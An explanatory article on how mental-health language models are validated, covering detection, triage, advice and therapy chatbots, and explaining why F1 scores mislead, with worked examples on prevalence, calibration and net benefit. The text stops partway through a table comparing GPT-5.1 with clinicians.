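# Clinical validation of mental-health language models: what tests with clinicians and patients would need to show before real-world use

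## What mental-health language models do and what it means to validate one

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Much of mental health care consists of talking and writing, so researchers have tried language models on most parts of it. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attempts into assessment and diagnosis, therapy (the subject of the most papers), education, and help for professionals.

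Clinically validating a language model means gathering evidence that it serves its intended purpose with the people it will affect. The evidence needed depends on the model's job. Four jobs matter most because each can change what happens to a person who may be ill: detecting a condition or a risk from text, sorting patients by urgency, advising a clinician, and conversing with a person in distress.

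### Four uses and what each one claims

Detection means inferring from people's words that they have a condition or are in danger. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, using chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to the age of 25. Four counsellors from its suicide-prevention unit read 100 chat histories and marked which of 16 risk factors each one contained, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan and earlier attempts. The factors come from the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, a checklist that turns them into a score and one of four risk levels. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then filled in the same checklist from the same chats. The study tests the fairly narrow claim that the model's ratings agree with those of trained readers.

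Triage, or sorting by urgency, is a first assessment of what kind of help someone needs and how soon. A mental health professional usually does it by phone or in person, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-based risk assessment tools for sexual, reproductive and mental health*. Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, gave 22 short written descriptions of psychiatric emergencies to three versions of GPT-4 and compared the models' triage with that of clinicians. A triage model is meant to put people in the right order when staff are short. Under-triage leaves someone in danger waiting, while over-triage takes a counsellor away from somebody else. A model that is good at detection may still triage poorly, because a large share of callers to a suicide line have suicidal thoughts and the service needs to know who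 must get a call back within minutes. The review protocol *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, which covers referral letters across medicine, treats triage performance as specific to one clinical pathway and one level of urgency, not as a transferable skill.

A clinician may also ask a model what to do for a patient. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 invented cases, each written in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which the US drug regulator has approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. When asked an open-ended question about what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to the clinician, 36% to the relative and 18% to the patient. Part of that gap may come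 from the wording, since the clinician's version always named the diagnosis and the other versions often gave only symptoms. An audit like this records what models recommend, but an advisory tool is meant to help clinicians make better decisions than they would have made alone, and testing that requires clinicians.

Other models talk directly with the person in distress. Salinas-Layana, Jiménez-Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Frameworks, Methodologies, and Tools for Evaluating Large Language Models*, cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to deliver therapy, that reported significant reductions in users' anxiety and depressive symptoms. Validating such a model means showing that people feel or function better because they talked to it, and that it does not harm them. Agreement with an expert's label cannot establish this, because many different replies to a despairing message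 might help and the effect may take weeks to appear. Salinas-Layana and colleagues make the same distinction in their review of support chatbots, which excludes models that only detect risk, sort patients or advise clinicians.

A model's *intended use* is the combination of task, users, setting and decision for which it is offered, and a validation result applies to that combination. If the krisenchat model's ratings had agreed perfectly with the counsellors', that would support using the model to fill in the checklist for a counsellor at the end of a case. It would be much weaker evidence for an alarm that has to go off after a caller's third message, because the model had complete counselling histories, with a median of 370 messages from the young person in the highest risk group. A school that wanted to scan pupils' essays with the same model would be changing the task, users, setting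 and decision, so it would need a new validation.

A model's name does not specify the exact product. Flathers and colleagues could identify a dated version for only five of their 41 models, and developers can update some of the others without notice. The team also queried the models directly, whereas consumer apps add their own instructions, safety filters, memory and often web search. The results may therefore not hold for the app a patient uses.

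### Counting right and wrong flags

Evaluating a model for detection or yes-or-no triage starts with counting. Suppose a clinic runs a model on text from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have depression.

| | Has depression (100) | Does not have depression (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person (170) | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Model does not flag the person (830) | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

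*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. *Prevalence* is the share of the whole group who have the condition, 10%. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 80 of 170, or 47%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and many of their benchmarks report the F1 score, which combines the two.

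A clinician holding a flag mostly wants to know the PPV, and the PPV depends on who is in the room:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The PPV drops to 14% when the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a population where 2% have depression. Among 1,000 people, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. Accuracy is even less useful at this prevalence, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of people.

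Prevalence matters when reading studies because researchers often set it themselves. Thomas and colleagues picked 25 chats from each of the four risk levels so that every level had enough cases, which makes "very high risk" a quarter of their sample. They acknowledge that the mix on a real crisis line differs. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which the mix does not directly affect. A PPV from such a sample would be too high for any service where very high risk is rarer.

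A single summary figure can also hide which kind of error a model makes. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Shin and colleagues on detecting depression from personal diaries. Without extra training, their model reached a balanced accuracy of 84.4% and a sensitivity of 92.9%. Those figures imply a specificity of about 76%, so the model wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the non-depressed cases. After extra training, the specificity was 95.5%. Which version is better depends on what happens after a flag. A clinic can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads to a two-minute conversation with a nurse, but not if it leads to a police visit.

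### Who settles what is true

All of these measures require knowing which people have the condition. The *reference standard* is the best available way of finding out. For many infections and cancers it is a laboratory result, but no blood test or brain scan can confirm depression. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a major depressive episode as at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. A clinician must also judge whether the symptoms cause real distress or impairment and whether something else explains them better. The strongest reference standard in practice is a structured diagnostic interview, in which a trained interviewer works through the criteria with set questions.

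Interviews are slow and costly, so many studies use questionnaires instead. The most familiar for depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9. People rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", giving a total between 0 and 27. A score of 10 or more is the usual cut-off for probable depression. Anyone can complete the PHQ-9 in a few minutes without a clinician, which makes it a tempting standard for testing models. But it measures how often symptoms occur without identifying their cause. Grief, thyroid disease and the depressed phase of bipolar disorder can all produce a high score, so a model that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would also reproduce the questionnaire's mistakes.

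Having people read the text and label it, as the krisenchat counsellors did, is cheaper still. How much these labels can be trusted depends first on *inter-rater reliability*, the extent to which independent raters give the same item the same score. Raw percentages of agreement are misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Flathers and colleagues had pairs of people check whether each chatbot answer advised seeing a professional. The pairs agreed on 77% of answers, but the raters said yes for 74% of answers, and two people saying yes at random 74% of the time would agree on about 62%. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only .39.

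If qualified people cannot agree on an answer, there is no fixed standard to judge a model against. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts, even those with the same training, disagreed about the right response to the same patient, so they built their audit without an answer key. Other teams take a majority vote, which makes the voting rule part of the reference standard. At krisenchat, a risk factor counted as present only if more than half of the four raters saw it. When two counsellors thought a chat revealed a suicide plan and two did not, the official answer was "no plan", and a model that flagged one would have been marked wrong. That rule is defensible for research but would be a strange choice for a system meant to alert people to risk.

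Raters can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users say it measures. The nurses' checklist records evidence-based risk factors, and Thomas and colleagues say that it does not give the probability that a particular person will attempt suicide. Matching the counsellors on every item would therefore show that a model can find risk factors in a chat. To claim that it predicts suicide, researchers would need to follow people over time to see who came to harm. The triage test by Thotapalli and colleagues raises a similar worry, because the team used ChatGPT to write the first drafts of its emergency descriptions. Models may do well on the test partly because the descriptions resemble the text that such models produce, and real callers are likely to be less orderly.

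*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for people and settings other than those in the study. The krisenchat sample contained only girls and young women aged 14 or over who sought help for themselves during a five-month period in 2021 and 2022. The researchers chose a narrow group because more than 85% of the service's contacts were female and a small sample works better when its members are alike. The results therefore don't show how the model would do with a middle-aged man, or with a teenager writing in slang that was not yet current in 2022; that would require a new test on those people.

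### How a treatment normally reaches the public

A new drug is usually tested in the laboratory and in animals, then in small groups of volunteers to find a tolerable dose, and then in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. A regulator examines the results before the drug goes on sale, and doctors and manufacturers continue to report side effects afterwards. Medical devices follow a similar route, with stricter demands for higher risks. Health chatbots could also be tested in stages. Salinas-Layana and colleagues adopt four stages from earlier work by Ding and colleagues, which are roughly as follows: feasibility and usability (whether people can use the chatbot), efficacy (whether it works under controlled conditions), effectiveness (whether it works in ordinary care), and implementation (whether services can run it at scale).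 A general-purpose chatbot, released as an assistant for everything, can reach millions of people without passing through any of these stages, including some who talk to it about their depression.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health depend on what counts as use. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 16% had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That is about 40 million people, but the definition is broad enough to include someone who only looked up the symptoms of a panic attack. A smaller group, 9% of all adults, had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion. Pew Research Center's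 *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reported a similar figure, with 10% of adults saying they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Published estimates vary far more than this. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found claims from 3% to 70% of AI users and put their own estimate at about 27%. The low end appears to come from an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional, but the share of people who have ever had such a conversation could be much larger. The 27% estimate is also problematic because it pools surveys that report a share of AI users with surveys, including KFF's, that report a share of everyone. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, against 36% for the rest. KFF's figure is safer to rely on,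 as long as readers remember how broad it is.

For most of these users, no professional sees what the chatbot wrote. In KFF's survey, 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63% of those users had told nobody about it.

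## What an F1 score measures and what it leaves out

Developers usually test a detection model on a benchmark before anyone tries it on patients. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models. When the task is sorting text into categories, the main score reported is usually some version of F1.

### Building a benchmark

The text comes first. Most of the classification datasets that Hu and colleagues list come from Reddit and other social media, where people write about their mental health in public. Someone then has to label each item. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, took suicidal examples from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum, and non-suicidal ones from other forums, including r/socialanxiety and r/geopolitics. As a check, two people independently labelled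 about 2% of the 37,821 posts. (How well forum membership stands in for a diagnosis is a separate problem.)

Other benchmarks label people instead of posts. In the depression task of eRisk, a yearly research competition, each team's system receives a Reddit user's discussion threads one at a time and decides after each one whether to raise an alert. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 102 depressed users and 807 controls.

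The builders then split the data into one part for training the model and another for testing it. *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues, 2024) used 557 Russian essays, 110 of them by patients with diagnosed depression. It held out 20% for testing, with the same share of patients in both parts. When one person wrote many of the items, a random split can put that person's writing in both parts, and a model could then do well by recognising the writer. A 2026 competition on suicide risk carried this risk because its 1,635 training posts came from only 153 users. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), a paper on that task, avoids the problem by keeping all of a user's posts on the same side of every split.

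### The formula and some recent scores

F1 combines precision (the PPV) and recall (the sensitivity). With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Eight of the 50 runs in the 2025 eRisk task had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, the same scores a system would get by flagging everybody when 11% of users are depressed. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.56, but the F1 is 0.20. A system that flags nobody has an F1 of 0, even though its accuracy is high when cases are rare.

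The best run in 2025 reached an F1 of 0.85. The top score in 2026 was 0.83, on 523 users, according to a competitor's report, *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026). *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on cases from psychiatry textbooks instead of social media. The best scored 0.75 at assigning broad diagnostic categories and 0.69 at naming specific disorders. Hasan and Saquer report much higher scores on their Reddit data, with 0.93 for detecting suicidal ideation and more than 0.99 for distinguishing posts in mental-health forums from posts about topics such as politics and sport. The second score fell to 0.96 on forums that had supplied no training data.

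These results can't be fairly ranked against each other because the tasks differ, and so does the proportion of cases in each test set. That proportion alone can change F1 substantially.

### One model, three scores

Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and give it 10,000 messages.

| Share of messages that are true cases | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV | F1 |
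|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% | 0.26 |

The model has not changed. As in the earlier clinic example, PPV falls as cases become rarer, and F1 falls with it.

The winning run at eRisk 2025 had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.77, which implies a specificity of about 96%. With the same error rates, its F1 would be about 0.95 at 50% prevalence and about 0.51 at 2%. Several of Hasan and Saquer's datasets are close to balanced by design, so part of the gap between their scores and eRisk's comes from the difference in prevalence. These conversions assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but often they don't, because the users of a live service differ from a research sample in more ways than how many of them are ill.

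The F1 score that a model needs to beat also changes with prevalence. Flagging everybody gives an F1 of 0.67 on the half-and-half set, 0.18 at 10% prevalence and 0.04 at 2%. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore worse than flagging everybody on the half-and-half set, but far better at 2% prevalence.

### Averages across categories

With several categories, each has its own F1, and researchers have to combine them into one score. *Macro F1* is the plain average, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. *Micro F1* adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all the categories and computes a single F1 from the totals. When every item gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy. *Weighted F1* is an average in which each category's F1 counts in proportion to the category's size.

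The choice of average matters a lot when cases are rare. For the model at 2% prevalence, F1 is 0.26 for the "at risk" category and 0.95 for "not at risk". The same 10,000 decisions give a macro F1 of 0.61, a micro F1 of 0.90 and a weighted F1 of 0.93. The gap was less extreme for Kuzmin and colleagues' best model on the essays, which had a macro F1 of 88.4% but an F1 of 81.1% on the depression class.

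The 2026 suicide-risk competition used weighted F1 to score its four risk levels. The most serious level, Attempt, made up 114 of the 1,635 training posts, or 7%. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes the system that came third among 53 teams, with a weighted F1 of 0.82 for risk level. If the test posts had the same mix, a system could reach that score with an F1 of zero on Attempt, as long as it averaged 0.88 on the other three levels. Nothing suggests that this system did so, but a reader could not tell from the weighted score alone.

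Macro averaging only partly solves this problem. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), one model never flagged a call as high risk and had a macro F1 of 41%. Three models on a related task flagged almost every call and scored 34% to 37%. Readers couldn't tell from such similar scores that the first model would miss every high-risk caller, while the other three would overwhelm staff with alerts.

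*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 simulated support conversations. The model with the highest average F1, 0.24, missed every conversation labelled severe. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.23 and caught them all, although it put only 28% of conversations at the right risk level, against 68% for the other model. The reported percentages imply that only eight conversations were labelled severe, so the results are stronger evidence that an average F1 can hide missed severe cases than that GPT-4o-mini is the safer model.

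### Errors with different costs

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, the messages a model correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the service with 2% prevalence also ran the model on 10,000 routine messages about appointment times, and the model flagged none of them. Specificity would rise from 90% to 95%, but F1 would stay at 0.26. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider this an important flaw for medical use, where each true negative can be a person spared an unnecessary intervention.

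The formula also gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm. A second model that flagged only 34 of the original 10,000 messages, 31 of them correctly, would also have an F1 of 0.26, even though it would miss 169 of the 200 people in danger. No crisis line would treat the two models as interchangeable. Which one it should prefer depends on the consequences of a false alarm, and it needs a threshold to decide.

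### Thresholds and calibration

Many detection models output a probability, and someone chooses how high it must be for the model to flag a case. With a lower threshold, the model catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The same model can therefore have different F1 scores at different thresholds, and a leaderboard usually shows only one of them.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from the medical decision. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 leaves that decision out. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Using a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

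A 10% threshold has this meaning only if the model's probabilities match how often the condition occurs, which is called *calibration*. It is usually checked with a plot of predicted probabilities against observed rates. For example, among people given a probability of about 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. F1 can't measure calibration because it uses the probabilities only to determine which side of the threshold each person falls on.

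Less accurate probabilities can even produce a higher F1 score. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, they found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. Correcting the probabilities lowered the F1 score at the 10% threshold, because sensitivity rose but precision fell. Under the surgeons' nine-to-one rule, that trade may well be worthwhile, but the F1 formula cannot take the rule into account. Statisticians call a measure *improper* if wrong probabilities can be expected to score better on it than the right ones, and F1 is improper at most clinically relevant thresholds.

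A change in prevalence can also spoil calibration. Suppose the running example's model learned its probabilities on the half-and-half set, where 90% of its flags were correct, and so gives a typical flag a probability of 90%. At 2% prevalence only 15.5% of those flags are correct, and a counsellor who trusted the 90% would be badly misled. Chiu's system wrongly gave nine people in the control group a depression probability above 0.97, apparently because they wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Training may have contributed, since Chiu weighted each depressed user 7.9 times as heavily as a control to make up for their rarity, and such weighting tends to raise the predicted probabilities.

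### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the cost of a false alarm into the score. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, weighted by the harm of a false alarm, per person (here, per message) tested:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

N is the number tested, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of a true case at which the service would still want to act. A service with p = 10% is willing to check ten messages to find one person in danger. It accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm counts for a ninth of a true positive. A service with p = 20% accepts up to four, so each false alarm counts for a quarter of a true positive. This weight also accounts for missed cases, because the benefit of finding someone is the harm avoided by not missing them.

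For the model at 2% prevalence, the calculation with p = 10% is 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/9, or +0.007. This is equivalent to finding about 71 people per 10,000 messages with no false alarms. With p = 20%, the same flags give 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/4, or about −0.007, because the service is less tolerant of false alarms.

| Strategy at 2% prevalence | F1 | Net benefit, p = 10% | Net benefit, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
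| Model in the running example (180 found, 980 false alarms) | 0.26 | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| Cautious model (31 found, 3 false alarms) | 0.26 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Flag everybody | 0.04 | −0.089 | −0.225 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show policies that a service can follow without a model. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls comparing a model with them a "sanity check". At p = 20% the first model fails this check, because the service would do better to flag nobody. Although the two models have equal F1 scores, the first is clearly better for a service that will check ten messages to find one case, while the cautious one is better for a service that will check only five.

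A model is better than flagging nobody only if its PPV exceeds p. Net benefit is positive when TP × (1 − p) > FP × p, which rearranges to TP/(TP + FP) > p, and TP/(TP + FP) is the PPV. This model's PPV is 15.5%, so it is useful when p is 10% and harmful when p is 20%.

At the other extreme, a service might care so much about each missed person that it should read all 10,000 messages. To find the 20 people the model missed, it would have to read the 8,840 messages the model didn't flag, 8,820 of them from people who are not in danger. That is 442 messages for each extra person found. A service willing to read that many has no use for the model as a filter, and working this out requires the number of true negatives.

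Net benefit still requires someone to choose p by judging how harmful each kind of error is, and sensible people will disagree. The usual solution is to plot net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, which gives a *decision curve*. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold between 5% and 40%, so the clinicians did not need to agree on a threshold before concluding that it could help.

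### How early the flag comes

F1 counts an alert as a true positive even if it arrives after the crisis. To account for delay, eRisk multiplies F1 by a speed factor based on the median number of threads a system needs before a correct alert. The factor is 1 for a single thread and falls as the median rises. The best 2025 run needed eight threads, which lowered its score from 0.85 to 0.82. Another run needed 69, and its score fell from 0.40 to 0.29. The competition also reports an error measure, ERDE, which penalises late alerts and weights a missed user about eight times as heavily as a false alarm. In net-benefit terms, that ratio corresponds to a p of about 11%.

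These measures count threads from the start of a user's record, but a clinician would want to know how long the person had been ill before the alert. Depressed users in the 2025 test set took part in an average of about 398 threads over 1,695 days (more than four and a half years), so eight threads is roughly a month of activity. Because the label applies to the user as a whole, a quick alert could reflect a lasting way of writing as easily as the start of an episode. Thread counts are also of little use for judging delay on a crisis line, where the delay that matters is in minutes.

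### What F1 is good for

F1 is easy to calculate because it needs only labels and flags, and it doesn't require agreement on how bad a false alarm is. Teams can use it to compare their systems on the same test set. It is also good for identifying weak models. The eight eRisk runs that did no better than flagging everyone can be ruled out without a decision curve. A system that can't distinguish depressed Reddit users from the rest, even after training on that task, is a poor candidate for a study with patients.

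This defence applies mainly to large differences in F1 on the same test set. The top two teams at eRisk 2026 had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82, but the winner's median alert came after nine threads and the runner-up's after four. Of the ten teams that completed the task, the one with the lowest F1, 0.71, had by far the highest precision, 0.95. A service with very few staff might reasonably choose that team's system because a smaller share of its alerts were false.

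Van Calster and colleagues advise against using F1 at all for models meant to support medical decisions. They judged 32 performance measures by two criteria: whether the right probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either stays purely statistical or accounts properly for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, repeats this finding. They recommend reporting a calibration plot, net benefit, a plot of the probabilities given to cases and non-cases, and the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case.

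Researchers disagree about which metrics should replace F1. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* recommends reporting recall together with the area under the precision-recall curve, but Van Calster and colleagues reject that area because, like F1, it leaves out true negatives. This dispute would matter less if benchmark papers reported the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) at a stated threshold. A clinic could then calculate the PPV at its own prevalence and the net benefit at its own p, assuming the model's error rates carry over to its patients.

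## Tests on text from real patients

Most benchmark labels are used in place of a clinician's diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) showed in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* that such labels can fail badly for schizophrenia. They trained classifiers on three kinds of social-media label, which they call proxy signals, and then tested the classifiers on people with a confirmed diagnosis. The classifiers mostly counted words and phrases, so they were much cruder than current language models, but these kinds of label are still common.

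### Three stand-ins for a diagnosis

The affiliation model was trained on 861 people who followed the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation. The self-report model was trained on 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis. For the appraised self-report model, two psychiatrists read tweets by 635 people who had made such statements and kept the 153 whose statements looked genuine. As controls, these three training sets also included ordinary Twitter users with similar levels of activity. The patient model was trained on posts by 68 hospital patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers.

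All four models then classified the same 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers, none of whom had appeared in the training data. The team reported F1 and the *AUC* (also called the AUROC), which here is the share of the 180 possible pairs of one patient and one volunteer in which the patient gets the higher score. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. A model with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score volunteers higher than patients.

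| Model | F1 on its own kind of data | AUC on its own kind of data | F1 on patients | AUC on patients | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

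The affiliation model scored best of the three on its own data but worst on patients. It had learned how followers of a support organisation write, and these include relatives, professionals and campaigners. Words like "stigma" and "illness" raised the score it gave a person, while swearing lowered it. It missed a patient who swore a lot, and it flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked that using a phone in day mode made them mentally ill. The appraised self-report model missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. All three proxies captured public talk about illness, which is common among healthy people and missing from many patients' writing.

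F1 is a poor guide to these results because calling all 29 people patients would give an F1 of 0.82, higher than any of the four models achieved. The appraised self-report model had an F1 of 0.70 even though it flagged nearly everyone and its AUC was no better than chance. Only the patient model usefully separated the two groups, and its F1 was still just below 0.82.

The test set was also very small. The patient model identified 14 of 20 patients, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 48% to 85%. It cleared 8 of 9 volunteers, which is compatible with a true specificity from about 57% to 98%. The comparison also put the proxy models at some disadvantage, because they were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked whether language on the two sites was similar, using a measure with a maximum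 of 1, and got 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. These high values are only weak reassurance, because a related check gave 0.91 between the affiliation group and the patients, and the model trained on that group failed completely. Some of the proxy models' drop in performance may therefore come from the change of site. The patient model's advantage does support training on data from patients, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

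These proxies were normal practice at the time. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. Twenty-five used membership of a community or network as a sign of illness, 17 used self-disclosure, and only one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Thirty-three of the 75 accepted their initial labels without checking them.

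A model can perform much worse when the proxy for depression changes, even on text from the same website. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, to tell members of Reddit's depression forum from users of a general forum. Its F1 was 0.82 on similar data but fell to 0.22 and 0.15 on two other Reddit datasets, which identified depressed users by their statements about a diagnosis. On the second of these, its AUC was still 0.84, so it could rank users fairly well, and much of the failure came from its threshold. A version that could use only signs of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms had a lower F1 on similar data, 0.64, but fell less, to 0.35 and 0.41.

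### How many studies use patients

Most studies still don't check models against real patients. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) included 41 studies published up to October 2025, of which 13 (31.7%) compared a model with clinicians' assessments of real patients. The others used substitutes such as exam questions, invented cases and social-media posts. The review excluded preprints and journals outside the top quarter of their field, so the figure describes the better-known journals. Much computer-science work is published elsewhere, where the share could be quite different.

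A broader review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), included 66 studies of general-purpose models. Of these, 37 used vignettes or simulations, 22 ran models on existing records, and 7 collected data as the model was used. Only two of the seven concerned screening or diagnosis. One compared a GPT-based depression screen with psychiatrists' diagnoses and found that it did better than a standard questionnaire, but the sample was very small.

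Combining the studies does not help much yet. Leung and colleagues pooled four estimates for GPT-4 and got a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 38% to 97%, and the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 2% to 100%. The pooled studies covered depression, anxiety, trauma and suicide risk, and their reference standards included symptom questionnaires, psychiatrists' diagnoses and the answer keys of invented cases, so the average is a poor guide to GPT-4's accuracy in any particular use.

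### Depression in interview transcripts

The strongest recent test of detection used the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, as its reference standard. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models transcripts of 555 American adults answering questions about stressful experiences and how they coped, but not about symptoms. Trained clinicians had separately interviewed the same people with the SCID and found major depression in 81 (14.6%).

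Accuracy across the models and conditions ranged from 49% to 86%. The best result was for GPT-4.1 Mini on depression, but a program that called nobody depressed would have scored about 85% on the same people. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues had already run the same model on these interviews with a slightly different prompt in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025), and they also reported its recall and F1. Those figures imply that it found 23 of the 81 depressed people and wrongly flagged 17 others. A small Llama model found 94% of the depressed people but also flagged about nine in ten of the others.

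GPT-4.1 Mini's written explanations suggest one reason for its misses. When it overlooked anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), its explanation often listed the symptoms and then mentioned that the person was coping, was working or had support, all of which can be true of someone who is ill. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the pattern would be a concern for a service whose patients tend to play down their difficulties. All five models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better on the same transcripts.

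Results look better when models rate how severe an illness is. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) used recordings of clinical trial interviews that covered the ten symptoms of a standard depression scale. Their system's scores had a correlation of 0.867 with expert ratings. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) reports average errors of less than one point, in most configurations, when models rated depression and dementia from history-taking interviews. An interview that covers each symptom gives a model far more information than a conversation about a stressful event. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a model that scored every patient five points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

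Shorter texts have given middling results. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Lho and colleagues in which hospital patients completed unfinished sentences. A language model given no examples had an AUC of 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk. Feeding numerical representations of the text into a separate classifier raised the AUC for depression to 0.84 but did not improve the AUC for suicide risk, which was 0.72.

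### Language models against practising clinicians

A model's accuracy is easier to judge alongside that of clinicians on the same material. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians from German hospitals, though a trained actor played the patients. The clinicians watched three filmed interviews portraying depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models read the transcripts. For each interview, both groups marked 100 possible symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. Three expert trainers agreed on the correct answers.

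| Simulated interview | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 68% |

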